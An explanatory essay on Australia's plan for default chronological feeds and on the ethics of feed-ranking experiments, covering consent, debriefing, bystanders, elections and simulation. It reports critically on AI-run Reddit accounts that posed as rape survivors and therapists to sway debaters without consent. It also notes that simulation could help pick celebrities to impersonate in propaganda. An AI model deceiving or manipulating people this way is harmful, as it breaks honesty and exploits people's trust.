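In September, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that the Australian government plans to make chronological feeds the default, with algorithmic feeds available only to users who opt in. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research, is among those who have supported chronological feeds. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* concluded from the Meta experiment that such feeds "may not improve social media".

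People who stay on the default chronological feed will probably spend less time on these platforms. Meta has repeatedly said that chronological feeds reduce engagement, and engagement also fell in its 2020 experiment. However, participants in that experiment could move to TikTok and YouTube. If Australia's rule covers every large platform, switching will be less attractive, and total use could fall further than the experiment suggests.

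The effect of switching to a chronological feed will vary by platform. On X in 2023, news organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, so Australian news outlets might gain from the switch. Political content was more common in the chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but less common on X and Bluesky. Facebook's chronological feed had less incivility but a larger share of content from untrustworthy sources. The government should not promise that chronological order will improve every feed.

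A time-ordered default is unlikely to change existing users' opinions soon. Neither Meta's experiment nor the one on X detected a political effect from switching the algorithm off, and if the explanation offered for the X result is right, Australians will keep seeing accounts that the algorithm once introduced to them. The default could matter more for new users, who would build their follow lists without the algorithm's suggestions, because first exposure to the algorithm appeared to move opinions on X. But that evidence comes from American adults who had deliberately chosen time order, and new users in Australia, many of them young, may respond differently.

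The policy would also change the feeds of most users in a country at once, which no experiment has done. If few people opt back in, posters will have less reason to write for an engagement-based ranking, though more reason to post often. Multinational accounts will still write for the engagement-based ranking used elsewhere. If the heaviest users opt in, as YouGov's American poll suggests they might, the people who post most could remain on the old feed while everyone else leaves it.

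Researchers could learn much more if Australia introduced the default region by region, in a random order. Friends tend to live near one another, so assigning whole regions would capture some of the spillover that individual assignment misses. If every platform has to switch on the same day, researchers must compare Australia with its own past or with countries such as New Zealand, and other events can distort those comparisons. Either way, they need a record of what Australians posted and saw beforehand, and they can only collect a full one before the change.

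## Consent, harm and privacy in ranking research

An experiment that reorders someone's feed changes what that person reads and uses posts by people who may never hear about the study. Most discussion of how to run such experiments fairly goes back to a Facebook experiment from 2012.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether friends' emotions on Facebook affect what people post, in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

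Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. Some users saw fewer positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user opened the feed, every post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. In two control groups, a similar share of posts was hidden at random. The hidden posts stayed visible on friends' own pages.

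The table shows how users' own writing changed compared with the control groups, in percentage points.

| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Negative | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest change the study found was one word in a thousand. Because it measured words rather than moods, it does not establish that anyone felt worse. But Merriman (2014) points out in *Ethical Issues in the Employment of User-generated Content as Experimental Stimulus* that a small average can hide a large effect on a few people. If a feed change seriously distressed one person in 10,000, an experiment of this size would harm about 69 people.

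Nobody asked the users whether they wanted to take part. The paper stated that everyone accepts Facebook's Data Use Policy when they join, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University, where two of the three researchers worked, did not review the study because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes.

A letter to the US Federal Trade Commission from the University of Maryland Francis King Carey School of Law (July 2014) rejected both arguments. The policy in force during the experiment did not contain the word "research", describe the study or its risks, give users anyone to contact or let them decline. The letter also warned that universities could avoid ethical review altogether by letting a company run experiments their researchers had designed.

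The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with people, because it was a private company. The editors stood by their decision to publish, but Verma was concerned that Facebook's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

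The letter is right about consent. People cannot give informed consent to a study they have not heard of, and accepting a website's terms gives them no information about the study.

### Does constant testing excuse researchers?

Defenders of the study argued that Facebook always hides most posts and constantly tests new ways of choosing them, so the experiment was normal practice for the site. The Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School noted that published research attracts criticism while private commercial tests escape it, even though the commercial tests probably carry greater risks and bring the public fewer benefits.

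Some evidence suggests that people judge experiments inconsistently. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, about 19 per cent objected when an employer introduced either of two retirement-plan policies for everyone, but 37 per cent objected when the employer tested one against the other. The descriptions never mentioned consent. In the four experiments where the researchers coded comments, 18 per cent of people who read about a test complained about missing consent or notice, compared with under 1 per cent of those who read about a policy for everyone.

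After running about 20 studies, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues concluded, unlike Meyer and colleagues, that people do not dislike experiments as such. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn says that people accept an experiment if they accept each policy in it, and that Facebook's mistake was to give users a feed they disliked. But even Meyer and colleagues' argument applies only when both options are unobjectionable, and hiding friends' good news may be objectionable. Before an experiment, researchers can describe each feed to a separate sample of users and ask whether it would be acceptable for a platform to give it to everyone.

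The argument that platforms constantly test their users anyway is strongest for researchers who analyse a test the platform would have run without them. It is weak for researchers who design the feed, as in the emotional contagion study, where the paper lists all three researchers as designers. If platforms expose people to risky tests without asking them, that is a reason to regulate platforms rather than relax the rules for universities.

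### Consent when knowledge changes behaviour

People who know that they have an "engagement-based" feed may start looking for outrage in it. Researchers can usually avoid this by describing everything that might happen to participants without revealing which feed each person has. They could explain in the consent form that posts will appear in a different order for four weeks, that some people will see more angry political posts than usual, that software will record what appears on screen, and that they will reveal the details at the end. They can also withhold their prediction, but not a risk that might lead someone to refuse, so it would be deceptive to call a more hostile feed "a new layout".

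A common objection to asking for consent is that people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse. This is a real drawback, but asking does not have to ruin recruitment. Of the 9,831 people who passed Gauthier and colleagues' check for active use of X, 8,363 (85 per cent) gave informed consent. They belonged to a paid survey panel, so other users would probably agree less often. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* quotes a more basic answer from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, who argues that if the risk of influencing results were enough to override consent, "informed consent would never be viable".

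US rules do allow a review board to waive consent. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions:

- The study carries no more than minimal risk.
- The waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- The research could not practicably go ahead without it.
- Participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

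Most ranking experiments would struggle to meet the third condition, because several teams have already changed people's feeds with their consent.

Some other social-media researchers have run experiments without participants' consent. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), researchers gave awards to Reddit users and did not seek consent because they wanted the interaction to be realistic. They planned to post a public explanation on Reddit when they published the study. Recipients who miss the post will never find out, though an unexpected award is unlikely to hurt anyone. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of vaccination adverts that a university approved without consent because Meta gave the researchers only totals. Using only totals protects readers' privacy but doesn't change how the messages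 affect them.

University approval does not settle the matter either. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI-run accounts to argue with people on a Reddit debating forum. According to Sen and colleagues, the accounts posted about 1,700 comments, and some posed as rape survivors or therapists. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the model's instructions falsely stated that users had consented. The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

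Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval, though the lead researcher received a warning. The committee later judged the risks minimal. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst said that people must hear about the risks of a study "even if those risks are low". The researchers never published the results of the experiment, in which users had unknowingly taken part.

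### Debriefing and withdrawal

Jeffrey Hancock, one of the emotional contagion researchers, later proposed telling users about an experiment afterward instead of beforehand. The researcher Mary Gray suggested that Facebook could have emailed participants the results, with links to the happy and sad posts they had missed. Facebook could also have let users delete their data. Debriefing is useful alongside consent but a poor replacement for it, because people cannot refuse an experiment that has already happened.

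A debriefing should also try to undo any harm. If participants saw false posts, researchers should give them a list of those posts with corrections. Survey questions may need corrections too, since people may first encounter a conspiracy theory when asked whether they believe it. In ranking experiments, researchers should show participants which accounts they followed during the study and make it easy to unfollow them. On X, new follows appeared to keep influencing feeds after the algorithm was turned off, so returning someone to the old setting may not restore the old feed.

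To make withdrawal practical, researchers need to give participants a button that restores their usual feed immediately and a date until which they can have their data deleted. Paying participants for each completed week is better than paying them once at the end, because someone who finds the feed upsetting can then leave without losing the money already earned. On a mock platform ranked by likes, researchers should also explain in the consent form that they can delete a person's records but cannot undo the effect that person's likes had on what others saw.

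### Hostile posts and vulnerable users

When Adam Kramer of Facebook apologised for the distress the study caused, some users described their own depression in reply and worried about what such an experiment might do to them. According to the University of Maryland letter, Facebook also acknowledged that the study may have included minors. Under the Common Rule, research with children generally needs the child's agreement and a parent's permission.

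Online researchers rarely meet their participants. Bit by Bit's *Further commentary* notes that this distance makes it harder to screen out people who need extra protection, notice when something goes wrong and put it right. Screening can also create a privacy problem if researchers keep a list of people with depression. One solution is to describe the posts people might see and ask anyone who might find them harmful not to join, without recording why. Brief questions about distress during the study can then catch problems that participants did not expect.

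Bit by Bit's *Replace, Refine, and Reduce* adapts three principles from animal research to digital experiments.

**Replace** means using a less intrusive method where possible. One team used rainfall to study emotional contagion. A rainy day lowers the share of positive posts in a city by about one percentage point, so rain in Seattle changes the feed of someone in New York who has friends there. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed Twitter users for a week instead of changing their feeds. Such studies avoid manipulation but make other causes harder to rule out.

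**Refine** means making the treatment as harmless as possible. Moving hostile posts down is safer than adding them. However, the experiment on X found that switching an algorithm on can have different effects from switching it off, so researchers cannot always learn the effects of adding exposure by removing it. If they need to add hostile posts, they should add the fewest that could answer the question.

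**Reduce** means recruiting no more people than necessary. The main effects in the emotional contagion study were about 0.02 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 39,000 people per group, or 157,000 across four groups, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. The study had about 155,000 in each group. Its researchers did not know the effect size in advance, and its smaller effects needed more people to detect. But *Bit by Bit* estimates that comparing each user's writing before and during the experiment might have allowed the study to use 350,000 fewer people. A study that is too small is also wasteful, because it exposes people to risk without answering its question.

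### How two studies of X handled data

Gauthier and colleagues had approval from the University of St. Gallen's ethics committee and asked separately for different kinds of data. Participants could take part without sharing their X usernames. The researchers told those who shared them how they would be used, and sharing them did not affect pay. The researchers collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 people followed, about half of those who finished the study. An optional browser extension saved the first 100 posts from each feed to a file on the participant's computer, and the participant then chose whether to upload it.

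*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect*, by Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues, describes a 28-day experiment in which participants read X through a research app that could block political leaders or all political content. Two universities' review boards approved it. Participants knew that the app would modify their feeds and would not record their use of X elsewhere. They could leave without penalty. They could also have their data deleted until the team removed identifying details, because after that nobody could tell whose records were whose. The researchers saw only de-identified data.

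A future study could combine the two approaches by asking separately about each kind of data and setting a clear deadline for deletion. People would then have more control than a single form gives them, and they would know how long that control lasts. However, researchers would have less data to work with. Gauthier and colleagues had too few follow lists to test their explanation for lasting effects very precisely.

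### Bystanders

Neither research team could ask permission from everyone whose posts appeared in a participant's feed. Jaidka and colleagues' participants came across 359,146 accounts, about 300 for every person who installed the app. The supplement quotes some of the posts, a few with account names, and anyone can search for the wording of a public post. Researchers can protect bystanders by scoring posts automatically, deleting the text, replacing account names with random codes and publishing invented or heavily reworded examples.

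Merriman argues that people whose posts are used in experiments have interests much like those of research participants. They may care about how a study uses their words, who appears to have written them and whether friends see them in a misleading context. He suggests asking for permission, which is reasonable on a small mock platform but impractical for hundreds of thousands of accounts on X.

A ranking experiment can also reduce the audience for people's posts. If it hides negative posts, someone who announces a death in the family might get fewer messages of support. When researchers assign a whole group of friends to one feed, as they should to measure spillover, one member's posts could disappear from nearly all their friends' feeds. The effect is much smaller for a celebrity, who will hardly notice if 1,000 scattered participants see fewer of their posts. A simple safeguard is to cap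 the share of any author's usual audience that the experiment can remove, and to exempt direct messages and urgent personal news.

Browser-based tools affect fewer people outside the study. *Outer Limits* (2026), which presents a way to alter what participants see on Reddit, notes that containing a change this way does not by itself resolve questions of deception, consent or debriefing.

### Experiments during elections

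Researchers often want to run studies near an election, when political posts are common. Jaidka and colleagues recruited for seven weeks and stopped when the US election cycle ended, partly because the result would change what people were discussing. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) asked some participants to follow new creators during the 2024 campaign. All had consented, knowing they might be asked to do this.

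Participants cannot consent on behalf of everyone else affected by the election result. Facebook's voting message produced hundreds of thousands of additional votes, which shows that a platform-wide experiment can be large enough to matter. An academic study can keep the risk negligible by limiting the number of participants in each constituency. If 20 people take part in a district that one candidate is likely to win by 500 votes, persuading all 20 to switch sides would change the margin by only 40. Researchers who expect a feed to favour one party and cannot keep the numbers this low should wait until after the vote.

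### What simulation leaves unresolved

Simulated users cannot suffer from a hostile feed or regret following an account, so simulation is the right place to try a risky ranking first. It does not remove every ethical problem.

Several simulations build their agents from individual survey answers. An age, job, state, voting history and hobby might together identify someone, and the language model may then produce abuse that the real person would never write. Drawing each trait separately from population statistics reduces this risk but produces some unlikely combinations. Li and colleagues gave their agents invented names and sampled their ages, genders and education levels, but they filled the feeds from a pool of 467,312 real tweets. Researchers still have a duty to protect the people who wrote such tweets, even when the study is a simulation.

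A simulation can produce a precise answer even if its agents don't behave like people. Condom-Tibau and colleagues warn that simulations depend on strong assumptions that are often untestable. Li and colleagues describe their simulation as a supplement to human studies, not a replacement. Its largest effect came from moving news to the top, and there is no comparable result from human studies. If a regulator ordered every platform to rank news first on the basis of that effect and it didn't hold for people, the mistake could affect far more people than a badly run experiment. Reports for policymakers should state which simulated effects researchers have checked against human behaviour.

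Software that finds the best way to promote reliable news could do the same for propaganda. In Li and colleagues' simulation, displaying news posts as if celebrities had written them raised news's share of agents' actions from 7.6 to 15.0 per cent. A dishonest campaign could use the same method to choose which celebrity to impersonate. The added danger is modest for campaigns that can already test adverts on real audiences, but simulation is cheaper and leaves no public trace. Researchers can publish their findings and evaluation methods while restricting access to any tool that automatically searches for the most persuasive message.

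Hoes and colleagues say that VIRENA, a mock social-media platform, simplifies ethical review because it has no connection to real accounts. That removes most risks to bystanders, but participants can still upset one another. Researchers can also set an AI agent to sound human, which raises the question of when to tell participants that it is an AI. They also suggest using VIRENA to test political messages before release, so a research group that shares the tool should ask how others plan to use it.

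### A staged protocol

One of the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's conditions for acceptable social experiments is that the number of people involved increases gradually. The emotional contagion study instead began with hundreds of thousands. Researchers who want to know whether an engagement-based feed makes political discussion more hostile than a chronological one could proceed in four stages, with an ethics board approving the limits before the first participant joins.

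| Stage | What researchers must show before moving on | What would stop the study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The feeds show clearly different posts, and predicted exposure to hostility stays below the agreed limit | The feeds barely differ, or a plausible setting exceeds the limit |
| Mock platform | Participants understand the consent form, can leave easily and reject false claims after debriefing | Distress exceeds the limit, moderators cannot control abuse, or corrections fail |
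| Small consented live trial | Feeds change as planned, data stay secure and no serious harm is common | The feed probably causes serious harm, data leak, or the platform changes its ranking and ruins the comparison |
| Wider consented trial | Outside reviewers approve each increase in size | Harm appears in any group, authors lose too much of their audience, or the trial could affect an election |

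Researchers simulate both feeds using several models of user behaviour, including one in which hostile posts attract the most replies. They publish their predictions before involving people. Reassuring results justify only moving to the next stage, because all the models could be wrong in the same way.

On a mock platform, consenting adults use the feeds for a few days. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends researcher-controlled sites for sensitive or potentially deceptive tests, because consent or debriefing is possible there. A short quiz can check whether participants understood the consent form. Asking them about the false claims again a week after the debriefing shows whether the corrections lasted.

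In a small live trial, about 300 adults use the feeds on their own accounts for two weeks, with a button to switch back. If none suffers serious harm, the researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. They cannot rule out rarer harm. A trial this size would have a 97 per cent chance of missing a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

In the wider trial, the number of participants rises in steps, perhaps to 1,000 and then 5,000. At each step, people outside the research team compare distress, withdrawals and exposure to hostile posts between the groups. Jaidka and colleagues registered a stopping rule in advance, but it concerned the number of completed surveys, and a trial also needs one for harm. Checking for harm five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. That is acceptable for deciding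 to pause the trial, but too high for publishing a claim that the feed is harmful. After the trial, the researchers restore everyone's old feed, help them review the accounts they followed, and survey them again a month later to check for lasting harm.
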